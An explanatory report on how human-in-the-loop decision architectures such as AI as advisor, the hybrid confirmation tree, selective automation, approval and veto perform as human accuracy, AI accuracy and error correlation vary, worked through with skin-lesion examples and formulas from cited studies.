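# How human-in-the-loop architectures perform as AI accuracy, human accuracy and operating conditions vary

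## What is a human-in-the-loop architecture, and what goes into a model of one?

A human-in-the-loop architecture is a way for a person and an AI system to share in making a decision. It sets who judges a case, in what order, what each judge sees, and whose judgement becomes the decision. These architectures are used in medical diagnosis, fact-checking and criminal justice, and more recently in supervising AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps with little direction. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, so some organisations must have an architecture and can choose only which one. A model of an architecture predicts how often it will be right, what kinds of mistake it will make and how much human work it will need.

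### One lesion, seven architectures

A dermatologist looks at a photograph of a skin lesion and judges whether it is malignant or benign. A biopsy can show which it is. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses two datasets of such cases, in which dermatologists judged lesions both with and without an AI's opinion.

Someone who calls a malignant lesion benign commits a miss, and someone who calls a benign lesion malignant raises a false alarm. Sensitivity is the share of malignant lesions that a judge calls malignant. Specificity is the share of benign lesions that a judge calls benign. The base rate is the share of all lesions that are malignant. Suppose 1,000 lesions come in, 50 of them malignant, and the dermatologist has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. She finds 45 cancers, misses 5, and raises 190 false alarms. Her accuracy, the share of all lesions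 she gets right, is 80.5%. (A judge who called every lesion benign would score 95% and find no cancer at all, so accuracy on its own is a poor description of anyone.)

The same lesion can go through seven architectures:

| Architecture | Who judges | What the person sees | Whose judgement stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | One dermatologist | The photograph | The dermatologist's |
| AI alone | The AI | Nothing | The AI's |
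| AI as advisor | The AI, then the dermatologist | The photograph and the AI's recommendation | The dermatologist's, on every lesion |
| Selective automation | The AI; a dermatologist where the AI is not confident | The photograph, in some versions with the AI's prediction | The AI's on confident cases, the dermatologist's on the rest |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | A dermatologist and the AI, separately; a second dermatologist if they disagree | The photograph only | The answer they share, or the second dermatologist's |
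| Approval | The AI proposes an action; the dermatologist authorises or refuses it | The proposed action and the evidence for it | The dermatologist's: no action without a yes |
| Veto | The AI starts an action; the dermatologist may stop it | The same, for a limited time | The AI's, unless the dermatologist stops it |

According to Berger and colleagues, predictive AI is most often paired with an expert as an advisor. A dermatologist, for example, may see the AI's recommendation straight away, or only after giving her own answer, which she can then revise. The order matters because of anchoring. As Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own.

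Selective automation needs a confidence threshold above which the AI's answer goes out unreviewed. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, study a version in which people get the uncertain cases together with the AI's prediction. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, extend the idea to multi-step work. One AI component, the generator, drafts an answer, and another, the verifier, scores the draft from 0 to 1 and gives feedback that the generator can use to revise it. The first draft whose score reaches the threshold goes out. If none does within a fixed number of rounds, the task goes to a human expert. The verifier may still pass a wrong answer, such as a figure from the wrong reporting year in response to a question about a financial report.

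Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) explain in *The hybrid confirmation tree* that the tree is close to a three-person majority vote in which an AI has one of the votes. A second dermatologist is consulted only when the first disagrees with the AI. With two possible answers, the second dermatologist has to agree with either her colleague or the AI, so at least one human has always chosen the final answer. Her judgement is meant to be as independent as the first dermatologist's. That may be harder to arrange in a clinic than in a dataset, since a dermatologist who receives only disputed lesions knows that there was a disagreement.

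Approval and veto make most sense where the AI's output is an action. Suppose the clinic's AI books patients in for surgery. Under approval, the booking waits until the dermatologist approves it; under veto, it goes through at the end of the day unless she cancels it. A person has the last word in both approval and AI as advisor, but an advised dermatologist has to produce a diagnosis, while an approving one only has to accept or reject an existing booking.

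### Gates and switches

At level 5 of an influential scale of automation, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion before carrying it out. Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that the step from approval to veto differs from the others on the scale because it changes the kind of causal role the human has.

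They define a person as *in* the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. This contribution is constitutive, and the person works like a gate. They define a person as *on* the loop if the process produces decisions by default, but the person can prevent, change or override them. This contribution is corrective, and the person works like a switch.

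One can apply the test by asking what happens if the dermatologist goes home. Under veto, every surgery the AI recommends still gets booked, but under approval none does. Decisions also stop under human alone, AI as advisor and the hybrid confirmation tree, so the human is a gate in those too. Under selective automation, the cases where the AI is confident go ahead and the rest wait. Baum and Laux allow for mixed cases like this, because the answer depends on which process one considers. In their example, a driver is in the loop for lane changes, which the car can't make without confirmation, and on the loop for the route, which the car chooses unless the driver overrides it.

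A correction can change a decision only if it arrives before the decision takes effect. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors who read logs of students' conversations with an AI learning assistant. The tutors' feedback could change how the assistant behaved later, but the students had already had the conversations, so the tutors had real oversight of the assistant but could not veto its replies.

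None of this shows whether the human does the job well. A dermatologist who clicks "approve" two hundred times without looking still counts as a gate. Baum and Laux would consider her in the loop but not providing oversight, which requires someone who is prepared to monitor the system and able to intervene. They think a well-designed switch may protect people better than a perfunctory gate.

### Why "keep a human in the loop" is not yet a design

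Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, where the human prevents unintended harm; to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions; and to machine learning, where the human supplies feedback for training. Depending on how it is used, the term can cover a manager who could in theory overrule a hiring algorithm or an annotator who labels training images.

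Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, classify human-in-the-loop set-ups using the oracle machine, a concept from computability theory. An oracle machine is a computation that can query an outside source, in this case the human. With trivial monitoring, the computation finishes without needing an answer from the human. With a single endpoint action, it makes one query at the end, and the human's answer is the output. With involved interaction, it can query the human repeatedly and use each answer in its later steps. These set-ups can differ greatly in safety and legal compliance.

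The "human" in the loop may be several people, even for one AI tool in one hospital. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that marks suspected bleeding on head scans. A radiologist or emergency clinician reads the marks and makes the decision. A senior radiologist audits decisions, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a gradual change in how well the AI performs. A rule requiring "a human in the loop" would not specify which of these people the hospital needs or how many scans each should look at.

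A person in the loop may also have little effect on the outcome. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, consider an operator who has full authority to overrule a system but no independent grounds for doing so, because all her information comes from that system. Their model uses information theory to measure how much of the outcome is due to the human's own contribution. They call broad policies of keeping humans in the loop misleading, because a system can comply with such a policy while the human contributes almost nothing.

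The designer of a human-in-the-loop architecture has to decide which cases go to a human reviewer, whether the reviewer sees the AI's answer before forming her own, how long she has to respond, and what happens if she does nothing.

### What goes in

The first two inputs are human accuracy and AI accuracy, either as single figures or split into sensitivity and specificity. A model also needs the error correlation, the degree to which the human and the AI err on the same cases. Two judges who are each right 80% of the time may fail on the same cases or on different ones, and one can correct the other only when they fail on different cases. Berger and colleagues represent the dependence between judges with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree.

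A model of AI as advisor needs two further inputs, which describe how the person responds when the AI disagrees with her. Acceptance of correct advice is how often she switches to the AI's answer when she was wrong and the AI was right. Acceptance of wrong advice is how often she switches to the AI's answer when she was right and the AI was wrong. Suppose the dermatologist was wrong about 100 lesions that the AI got right, and she changes her mind on 60 of them. Her acceptance of correct advice is 60%. If she was right about another 100 that the AI got wrong, and she changes her mind on 25, her acceptance of wrong advice is 25%. Berger and colleagues call these the hit rate and the false alarm rate, though the second term could be confused with false alarms about the lesions themselves. They assume that nobody changes her mind when the AI agrees with her.

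Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without enough checking. It appears in a model as a high acceptance rate for wrong advice. The AI Act mentions it explicitly and requires providers of high-risk systems to enable awareness of it, a duty that Laux and Ruschemeier examine in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. People also make the opposite error of ignoring good advice, which lowers the acceptance rate for correct advice.

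The remaining inputs are operating conditions, the circumstances other than the skill of the human and the AI. They include the base rate, the consequences of a miss and of a false alarm, the time available for each case, the workload, and changes in the mix of cases. The model's inputs probably affect one another. A dermatologist with only ten seconds per lesion is less accurate, and she may also rely more on the AI. Douer and Meyer acknowledge that their model assumes stable human and machine characteristics and leaves out time.

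### What comes out, and what to compare it with

Accuracy is the output most studies report. Misses and false alarms need separate counts because two architectures with equal accuracy can differ greatly in how many of each they make.

Human effort is another output. One measure is the review rate, the share of cases that a person examines. It is 100% under AI as advisor, zero under AI alone, and somewhere between under selective automation. The hybrid confirmation tree needs one human judgement per case plus one more for each disagreement. Reviewer accuracy, the share of reviewed cases that end with the right decision, measures the result of that effort. For selective automation, it also helps to track the cases that nobody reviews. Cho and Sun do this with the automation rate (the share of tasks on which the AI's answer is released without review) and the error rate among those released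 answers. An error rate averaged over all tasks could be low because the experts were accurate, even if many of the unreviewed answers were wrong.

The last output is the loss under bad conditions, such as a week when the caseload doubles or a new camera on which the AI does worse. This loss and the kinds, frequency and severity of errors make up an architecture's risk profile.

These figures mean little unless they are compared with the accuracy of both the human alone and the AI alone. Suppose the dermatologist is right on 75% of lesions, the AI on 90%, and the dermatologist with the AI's advice on 82%. The advice has made the dermatologist seven points more accurate, but the combination is still eight points less accurate than the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, call it augmentation when a combination beats the human alone,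 and synergy when it beats both the human alone and the AI alone. Other writers call synergy complementarity. Many studies test only for augmentation. Of the 1,955 effects from experiments with generative AI that Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled in *AutoAnalysis*, only 171 came with a measurement of the AI working alone.

A comparison with the AI alone is sometimes hard to add after a study is finished. For example, an experiment that gives some judges an AI recommendation and others none has no group in which the AI decides by itself. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) partly solves this with a method that puts upper and lower bounds on the difference between the AI's errors and the human's. An organisation needs the AI's accuracy on its own even if it has good reasons, such as legal accountability, never to let the AI decide alone. Without that figure, it cannot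 know how much keeping the person raises or lowers accuracy.

### Kinds of model

Five kinds of model turn the inputs into outputs:

- A probability tree follows a case through each branch (human right, AI wrong, human keeps her answer) and adds up the probabilities of the branches that end well.
- Signal detection theory separates how well a judge can tell two things apart from how readily she says "yes", and Berger and colleagues apply it to telling correct advice from incorrect.
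- Bayesian information models describe what evidence each side holds and how the person combines the two, which lets *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) include correlation neglect, the mistake of treating the AI's recommendation as independent evidence when it rests partly on what the person already knows.
- Queueing models have cases arriving at some rate and waiting for a limited number of reviewers, so they can show when a backlog forms.
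- Simulation generates a large number of artificial cases, or replays recorded human and AI judgements under a new rule, and counts what happens.

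## How does each architecture's accuracy change as the human or the AI improves?

When an AI becomes more accurate, only part of the improvement reaches the final decision. The size of that part depends on how the architecture handles disagreements between the human and the AI. *Beyond AI advice*, by Berger and colleagues, gives one formula for the accuracy of AI as advisor and another for the hybrid confirmation tree, both derived by sorting cases by whether the human and the AI were each right.

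### One thousand lesions

Suppose a dermatologist diagnoses 80% of lesions correctly, an AI diagnoses 85% correctly, and their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't change the chance that the other is wrong. Real errors overlap more than this because some lesions are hard for everyone. Out of 1,000 lesions, both are right on 680, only the dermatologist is right on 120, only the AI is right on 170, and both are wrong on 30.

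When there are only two possible answers, two judges who are both wrong must agree, so neither architecture catches those 30 mistakes. Both architectures are also correct on the 680 cases that both judges get right, so the architectures differ only on the 290 cases where the judges disagree.

When the AI is an advisor, the dermatologist settles each disagreement herself. Berger and colleagues found that, on average across ten datasets, people who disagreed with the AI accepted its advice 34% of the time when it was right and rejected it 80% of the time when it was wrong. At those rates, she keeps her answer on 96 of the 120 lesions that only she gets right and switches to the AI's answer on 58 of the 170 that only the AI gets right. Adding the 680 that both get right gives 834 correct out of 1,000, or 83.4%.

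Under the tree, a second dermatologist settles each disagreement by making her own judgment of the lesion. If she is also right 80% of the time, she gets 232 of the 290 right. This brings the total to 912 correct answers, or 91.2%.

In general, let $p_H$ be human accuracy, $p_{AI}$ AI accuracy, $a_c$ the acceptance of correct advice and $a_w$ the acceptance of wrong advice. Then:

$$\text{Advisor} = p_H\,p_{AI} + p_H(1-p_{AI})(1-a_w) + (1-p_H)\,p_{AI}\,a_c$$

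$$\text{Tree} = p_H\,p_{AI} + p_H(1-p_{AI})\,p_H + (1-p_H)\,p_{AI}\,p_H = p_H^2 + 2p_H(1-p_H)\,p_{AI}$$

The two formulas differ only in that the tree has $p_H$ where the advisor has $1-a_w$ and $a_c$. Accuracy therefore depends on how well people diagnose lesions in the tree, and on how well they judge advice when the AI is an advisor. In this example, the second dermatologist and the advised one both reject 80% of wrong AI answers, so the whole gap of 7.8 points comes from correct advice that the advised dermatologist turned down.

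The tree also needs more human judgements per lesion, 1.29 compared with 1. If two dermatologists voted without AI, and a third looked only when they disagreed, they would reach 89.6% and need 2.32 judgements per lesion.

### As the AI improves

The table keeps the dermatologists at 80% and the acceptance rates at their averages, and changes only the AI.

| AI alone | AI as advisor | Hybrid confirmation tree | Lesions that need a second dermatologist |
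|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77.7% | 83.2% | 44% |
| 70% | 80.0% | 86.4% | 38% |
| 80% | 82.2% | 89.6% | 32% |
| 85% | 83.4% | 91.2% | 29% |
| 90% | 84.5% | 92.8% | 26% |
| 95% | 85.7% | 94.4% | 23% |

Raising AI accuracy by 10 points raises overall accuracy by 2.3 points under AI as advisor and 3.2 points under the tree. The tree also requires less human work, because a better AI disagrees with the first dermatologist less often.

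There are three crossing points here. Advice helps the dermatologist when she is wrong, the AI is right and she switches. It harms her when she is right, the AI is wrong and she switches. The two effects balance when

$$p_{AI} = \frac{p_H\,a_w}{p_H\,a_w + (1-p_H)\,a_c}$$

which for this dermatologist is about 70%. An AI less accurate than that makes her worse than she would be with no AI at all.

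The next crossing point concerns whether her final say improves on the AI. It does when she rightly refuses wrong advice, and it does damage when she refuses correct advice. These balance when

$$p_{AI} = \frac{p_H(1-a_w)}{p_H(1-a_w) + (1-p_H)(1-a_c)}$$

or about 83%. So AI as advisor achieves complementarity only while the AI is between 70% and 83% accurate, and even at the best point in that range the gain over the better of the two is just over two points. The 85% AI in the example is already past it, which is why the pair scores 83.4% and the AI alone scores 85%.

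For the tree, the upper limit is higher. Its answer differs from the AI's only when both dermatologists contradict the AI. The tree therefore beats the AI alone for as long as two dermatologists who agree with each other are more likely to be right than the AI is. The chance that two agreeing dermatologists are right is

$$\frac{p_H^2}{p_H^2 + (1-p_H)^2}$$

which comes to 0.64/0.68, or 94%. At the lower end, the difference between the tree and one dermatologist is $p_H(1-p_H)(2p_{AI}-1)$, so under independence the tree beats her whenever the AI is better than a coin flip.

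These estimates assume that acceptance rates stay fixed, but in practice they would change. At fixed rates, even a perfect AI would bring the dermatologist's accuracy only to 86.8%, because she would still reject two thirds of its corrections. Someone working with a perfect AI would presumably notice that it was always right and accept more of its corrections.

In an experiment in *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025), people followed the AI more often when its stated accuracy was higher, but how confident they felt about a case mattered at least as much. When they felt confident, they followed the AI 16% of the time at a stated accuracy of 51%, and 30% of the time at 80%. When they felt unconfident, they followed it about 40% of the time even at 51%.

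How often people accept correct and wrong advice also differs a lot between settings. The quiz teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) missed only 3.9% of their opportunities to take correct help from an AI, compared with the 66% that the averages above imply. Wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right, but those cases include ones where the AI was also right, so they must have accepted wrong advice more than 1.7% of the time when they received it. A team like that might do better with an advisor than with a tree.

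### As the dermatologists improve

The crossing points rise as the human gets better:

| Dermatologist's accuracy | The AI's advice helps her if its accuracy is above | The AI alone beats AI as advisor above | The AI alone beats the tree above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 47% | 65% | 69% |
| 70% | 58% | 74% | 84% |
| 80% | 70% | 83% | 94% |
| 90% | 84% | 92% | 99% |

When two weak judges agree, they are still often wrong. Two people who are each right 60% of the time are right only 69% of the time when they agree, so an AI that is right 75% of the time would do better without them. Two people who are each right 90% of the time are right almost 99% of the time when they agree, and very few AIs would beat that on a hard task.

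In this range, improving the human raises accuracy more than improving the AI. With the AI at 85%, raising the dermatologist from 70% to 80% lifts AI as advisor from 76.6% to 83.4% and the tree from 84.7% to 91.2%. Each gain is more than twice the gain from raising the AI's accuracy by ten points. The comparison is a bit unfair for the tree, because improving the human there means training two dermatologists.

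The order of the two dermatologists doesn't affect the tree's accuracy, even if they differ in skill, because the tree is a majority vote among three judges. With one dermatologist at 70%, the other at 90% and the AI at 85%, the tree scores 91.9% in either order. But the better dermatologist sees every lesion if she goes first and only 36% of them if she goes second. Berger and colleagues recommend the second position for scarce senior staff.

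### Ten datasets, replayed

To test the formulas, Berger and colleagues collected 41,809 judgements by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases. The ten datasets cover skin cancer, colonoscopy, deepfakes, news headlines, online reviews and predictions of criminal rearrest. For each case, they took every ordered pair of people who had judged it without AI, put the AI's answer between them, and recorded the decision the tree would have produced. They then compared the tree's accuracy with that of people who had received the AI's advice.

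Nobody in these datasets worked as a tiebreaker. The results for the tree come from recombining answers that people gave for other reasons, whereas people actually used the AI as an advisor. A real tiebreaker might examine disputed cases more carefully, or might tire from seeing only those cases.

The tree did better in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). For four of the individual datasets, the interval includes zero, and one of these, a skin cancer dataset, has only 24 images. Part of the gain may come from extra human work, because the tree required a second person in between 20% of cases (for expert endoscopists) and 49% (for fake hotel reviews). The paper's results section gives this range as 22 to 49%, but its table lists the 20% figure.

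People and AI disagreed in about a third of cases. The AI was right and the person wrong in 21% of all cases, and the person was right and the AI wrong in 13%. When the AI was right, the tiebreaker sided with it 71% of the time, compared with 34% for advised people. When the AI was wrong, the tiebreaker rejected its answer 47% of the time, compared with 80% for advised people.

That 47% is the main departure from the formula. The AI was right in 77% of cases overall, so the figures for disagreements imply that the people were about 69% accurate. An independent tiebreaker with that accuracy should side with a correct AI and reject a wrong one 69% of the time each. People sided with a correct AI 71% of the time, which is close to that prediction, but they rejected a wrong one only 47% of the time because the cases that misled the AI tended to mislead them too.

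With these rates in the worked example, the second dermatologist correctly diagnoses 121 of the 170 lesions the AI got right and 56 of the 120 it got wrong. The tree's accuracy falls from 91.2% to 85.7%, only 2.3 points above AI as advisor and 0.7 above the AI alone. The AI alone overtakes the tree once its accuracy reaches about 87%, instead of 94%. The 85.7% figure is probably too low for dermatologists who are 80% accurate, since the rates come from less accurate people. But the 91.2% figure, which assumes independence, is clearly too high.

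The AI's mistakes also reduce the tree's accuracy more. When the AI was right, the tree was 10.4 points more accurate than advised people and 15.9 points more accurate than people alone. When the AI was wrong, the tree was 11.9 points less accurate than advised people and 17.2 points less accurate than people alone. The tree was more accurate overall because the AI was right more than three quarters of the time. The least accurate AI in the set, ChatGPT 3.5 judging news headlines, was right on 52% of them, counting "unsure" as wrong. In that task, the tree's three-point lead could easily be due to chance.

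Five of the studies had the same people judge with and without AI, so Berger and colleagues could split those people into thirds by skill. Compared with taking advice, being first in a tree gained the weakest third 8 points, the middle third 3.2 and the strongest third 1.9. The tiebreaker's skill mattered a great deal:

| First person | Weak tiebreaker | Middling tiebreaker | Strong tiebreaker |
|---|---|---|---|
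| Weak | −1.0 | +9.3 | +17.0 |
| Middling | −3.3 | +3.3 | +9.7 |
| Strong | −2.9 | +2.1 | +5.6 |

(Percentage points relative to AI as advisor.) With a weak tiebreaker, everyone would have done better just taking the AI's advice.

The tree did worst on the hotel review dataset, where nearly everyone was a weak tiebreaker. People correctly told genuine reviews from fake ones 51% of the time, against 87% for the AI. A tiebreaker with 51% accuracy rejects about half of the AI's correct answers in disagreements, and the independent formula gives the tree an accuracy of only about 70%. When people in that study saw the AI's prediction together with its stated accuracy, they beat the tree by 6 percentage points. In a wider comparison with 16 conditions where the AI also gave some form of explanation, the tree was more accurate in 11, about equal in two and less accurate in three, all three from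 the hotel reviews.

### Reluctance and discernment

Berger and colleagues use signal detection theory to tell whether a dermatologist makes poor use of advice because she misjudges its quality or because she is too reluctant or too ready to accept any of it. Imagine that each piece of advice gives her some impression of how sound it is. Correct advice gives a stronger impression on average, but the two kinds overlap, and she accepts whatever passes her cut-off. Her discrimination, $d'$, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Her response bias, $c$, is the position of her cut-off relative to the midpoint between them:

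$$d' = z(a_c) - z(a_w) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(a_c) + z(a_w)\right]$$

Here $z$ turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A $d'$ of zero means she can't tell correct advice from wrong advice. She leans towards rejecting advice when $c$ is positive and towards accepting it when $c$ is negative.

The dermatologist accepts 34% of correct advice and 20% of wrong advice, which gives a $d'$ of about 0.43 and a $c$ of about 0.63, so she is poor at telling correct advice from wrong and reluctant to accept either. If she became more willing to accept advice but no better at judging it, her accuracy could rise from 83.4% to at most 85.7%, barely above the AI alone. She would then be accepting roughly 85% of correct advice and 72% of wrong advice. To match the independent tree's 91.2%, she would need a $d'$ of about 1.7, four times her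 current value.

How willing a person should be to accept the AI's advice depends on who is more accurate. If they are equally good, a neutral cut-off is best, and if the AI is better, the person should accept more. Berger and colleagues found that people in the hotel review study could have caught up with the tree just by accepting more advice, because the AI was much better than they were. For book reviews, where people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, the cut-off was already close to neutral, and only a much better ability to tell good advice from bad would have helped. People did not seem to set their cut-offs sensibly, since the weakest performers had the most to gain from accepting advice but were not systematically more willing to accept it.

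Berger and colleagues blame both poor discrimination and reluctance for the advisor's lower accuracy. Their average figures point more towards reluctance. A tiebreaker who sides with a correct AI 71% of the time and with a wrong one 53% of the time has a $d'$ of about 0.48, hardly better than the advised person's 0.43. The tiebreaker's $c$, however, is about −0.31. On this reading, a second person is not much better at spotting when the AI is right. She just has no earlier answer of her own to defend. (Averages over such different datasets can only support a rough comparison.)

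The signal detection model correctly predicted whether the tree or the advisor would do better in 37 of 41 comparisons across datasets, types of explanation and skill groups. This is weaker evidence for the model than the count suggests, because its inputs included acceptance rates measured in the same data, and because the tree won so often that always predicting a tree win would have been nearly as accurate. However, the model also correctly predicted the tree's two clearest losses, both in the hotel review study, which counts in its favour.

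Discrimination seems the harder of the two to improve. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI that used both photographs and specifications. Some people saw only its combined advice, and others also saw its advice from each source alone. The AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two sources agreed. Seeing that the sources agreed made people follow the advice more, whether it was right or wrong, but seeing that they disagreed did not change people's behaviour. In signal detection terms, the extra information changed $c$ and left $d'$ about the same.

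### Advice that comes with a strength

In Berger and colleagues' formula, a person either accepts or rejects advice. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models advice as evidence that can be strong or weak. The worker multiplies the AI's evidence by a trust factor, which is 1 if she gives it full weight, and adds the result to her own evidence. As the AI improves, the best performer changes from the human alone to the pair and then to the AI alone, the same three regions as in Berger and colleagues' formula.

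In the worked example, however, the dermatologist reaches 90.9% if the AI's evidence doesn't overlap with hers and she gives it full weight. That is almost as accurate as the independent tree, without a second dermatologist. A weak AI doesn't make her less accurate, because weak evidence hardly changes her judgment. The 70% crossing point therefore applies to someone who accepts advice at the same rate however poor the AI is. In Kong and colleagues' model, advice reduces accuracy only when the worker already has much of the AI's evidence and doesn't allow for the overlap.

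Real workers gave the AI much less than full weight. In ChatBench, a dataset in which 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with one of two older language models, GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b, AI assistance raised accuracy by 21 points. But Kong and colleagues estimate that the weight people gave the AI, called the trust factor, was only 0.285. At that weight, the dermatologist would reach about 87.2% accuracy. GPT-4o alone was more accurate than the people using it, and in a simulation, better-calibrated trust recovered about 2.6 points. With Llama-3.1-8b, it recovered almost nothing.

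People can weigh advice by its strength only if the AI's confidence tells them something. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measure this as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer from the AI carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. At 50%, the confidence scores are useless. In their model, the person follows the AI once its confidence passes the point where it is as likely to be right as she is, and otherwise keeps her own answer. Selective automation would apply the same rule without relying on her to follow it. The combined accuracy is

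$$p_H\left[p_{AI}\,\Phi(r) + (1-p_{AI})\,\Phi(r+d)\right] + p_{AI}\left[1-\Phi(r)\right]$$

$$r = \frac{\text{logit}(p_H) - \text{logit}(p_{AI})}{d} - \frac{d}{2}$$

where $d$ is the distance between the AI's confidence when right and when wrong, in standard deviations, $\Phi$ is the share of a normal curve below a given point, and logit is the logarithm of the odds. The expression in the first square brackets is the review rate under selective automation.

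If the 85% AI's confidence is higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 86% of the time ($d$ = 1.5), the dermatologist decides 24% of lesions and the overall accuracy is 90.6%. This is close to the independent tree's accuracy, with less than a fifth of the human judgements. If the AI is instead right 88% of the time, but its confidence is higher for a right answer than for a wrong one only 58% of the time ($d$ = 0.3), fewer than 2% of lesions go to the dermatologist and the overall accuracy is 88.0%. The more accurate AI gives a worse overall result, which Li and Steyvers call an inversion.

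If the AI improves and its confidence stays equally informative, selective automation gains more than the other architectures. As the AI goes from 70% to 95% with $d$ at 1.5, accuracy rises from 85.9% to 95.8%, and the dermatologist's share of the lesions falls from about 50% to 5%. This assumes that the organisation has set the threshold correctly and, generously, that the dermatologist is still right 80% of the time on the lesions the AI finds difficult.

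Li and Steyvers tested the advisory version on 110 people, who watched three-second animations of moving dots and judged which colour was most common. The AI's accuracy and the quality of its confidence scores varied between participants. People did better when the scores were more informative. Inversions appeared in the results as well as in the theory.

### The tree against three people

Where an organisation already pays for several opinions on each case, it may care more about how the tree compares with a panel of people. Berger and colleagues examine this in *The hybrid confirmation tree*. Replacing one of three human voters with an AI changes the majority's accuracy by $2p_H(1-p_H)(p_{AI}-p_H)$. So the tree beats three people whenever the AI is more accurate than one of them. With dermatologists at 80%, that gives three regions:

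- If the AI is below 80%, the tree beats the AI but not the three dermatologists.
- If it is between 80% and 94%, the tree beats both.
- If it is above 94%, the tree beats the three dermatologists but not the AI.

The middle region runs from 60% to 69% when people are 60% accurate, and from 90% to 99% when they are 90% accurate. The tree can also do worse than both the AI and the panel, but only if the people and the AI are all worse than chance.

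Berger and colleagues tested this on two datasets on skin cancer, two on geopolitical forecasting, one on deepfakes and one on criminal rearrest. As in the later paper, they recombined judgements that people had already made. The tree was more accurate than a three-person majority in all six datasets, by between 2.3 points for criminal rearrest and 10.4 points for skin cancer, and it needed 28 to 44% fewer human judgements. It also beat majorities of 15 people. These results use the AI threshold at which the tree was most accurate, which could have overstated its advantage, but the differences remained when the researchers chose the threshold on one part of the data and tested it on another.

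The AI alone was more accurate than the tree in all six datasets. This is surprising for criminal rearrest, where the AI was only slightly more accurate than a single person, because the formula that assumes independent errors predicts that the tree would be more accurate in that case. When Berger and colleagues added the measured overlap between the judges' errors to the model, it correctly predicted that the tree would be more accurate than the panel but less accurate than the AI in all six datasets.

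## What happens when the human and the AI make the same mistakes?

Suppose a dermatologist and an AI each misdiagnose 20 of the same 100 lesions. The number they both get wrong can be anywhere from 0 to 20.

| Both right | Only the dermatologist right | Only the AI right | Both wrong | Error correlation | Best possible result | AI as advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 | −0.25 | 100 | 82.8 |
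| 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 0 | 96 | 82.2 |
| 69 | 11 | 11 | 9 | 0.31 | 91 | 81.5 |
| 76 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 0.75 | 84 | 80.6 |
| 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 1 | 80 | 80.0 |

The best possible result is the score of someone who always knows whether to believe the human or the AI. The last column again uses the average acceptance rates from *Beyond AI advice*. Its scores hardly change as the two share more mistakes, because a dermatologist who rejects two thirds of correct advice gains little even when the AI's errors differ from their own. An architecture that settles disagreements well can lose much more when the errors overlap.

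*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) calls the share of lesions that only the human gets right the opportunity, and the share that only the AI gets right the risk. Handing a case from the AI to the human corrects an error if only the human gets it right, and creates one if only the AI does. The opportunity equals the AI's error rate multiplied by the human's accuracy on the cases the AI gets wrong, so accuracy on those cases matters more than the human's overall accuracy. In the ten datasets of *Beyond AI advice*, people were right on about 73% of the cases the AI got right and 57% of those it got wrong, an error correlation of roughly 0.15.

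When the human and the AI make different errors, the difference helps only if someone acts on it. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) derive conditions for complementarity based on how well the human and the AI correct each other's errors. They find that complementarity is still possible despite automation bias if the errors are different enough. They also describe a "dominance trap", in which a large AI advantage makes complementarity harder to achieve because people stop correcting the AI.

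### The tree with correlated judges

The hybrid confirmation tree depends on two correlations, one between the human and the AI and one between the two humans. Berger and colleagues measure both with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often two judges agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracies. Two independent judges who are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of cases, so raw agreement would make them look much more alike than they are.

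Berger and colleagues generate correlated answers by treating the first dermatologist as an "opinion leader". The AI copies her answer with some probability and otherwise answers independently, at whatever accuracy keeps its overall accuracy fixed. The second dermatologist is simulated the same way, with her own copying probability. The copying is only a way to give the simulated judges the right amount of agreement. When a follower is as accurate as the leader, the copying probability is $\kappa$.

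Let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the AI's accuracy when the first dermatologist is right and wrong, and $h_1$ and $h_0$ the second dermatologist's. The tree's accuracy is then

$$p_H\left[m_1 + (1-m_1)h_1\right] + (1-p_H)\,m_0 h_0$$

The next table works this out for dermatologists who are 80% accurate. The middle columns assume an AI that is 85% accurate.

| Human–AI kappa | Human–human kappa | Tree | Three-person majority | AI accuracies at which the tree beats both the AI and the majority |
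|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 91.2% | 89.6% | 80–94% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 87.6% | 86.1% | 80–89% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 83.4% | 82.4% | 80–83% |
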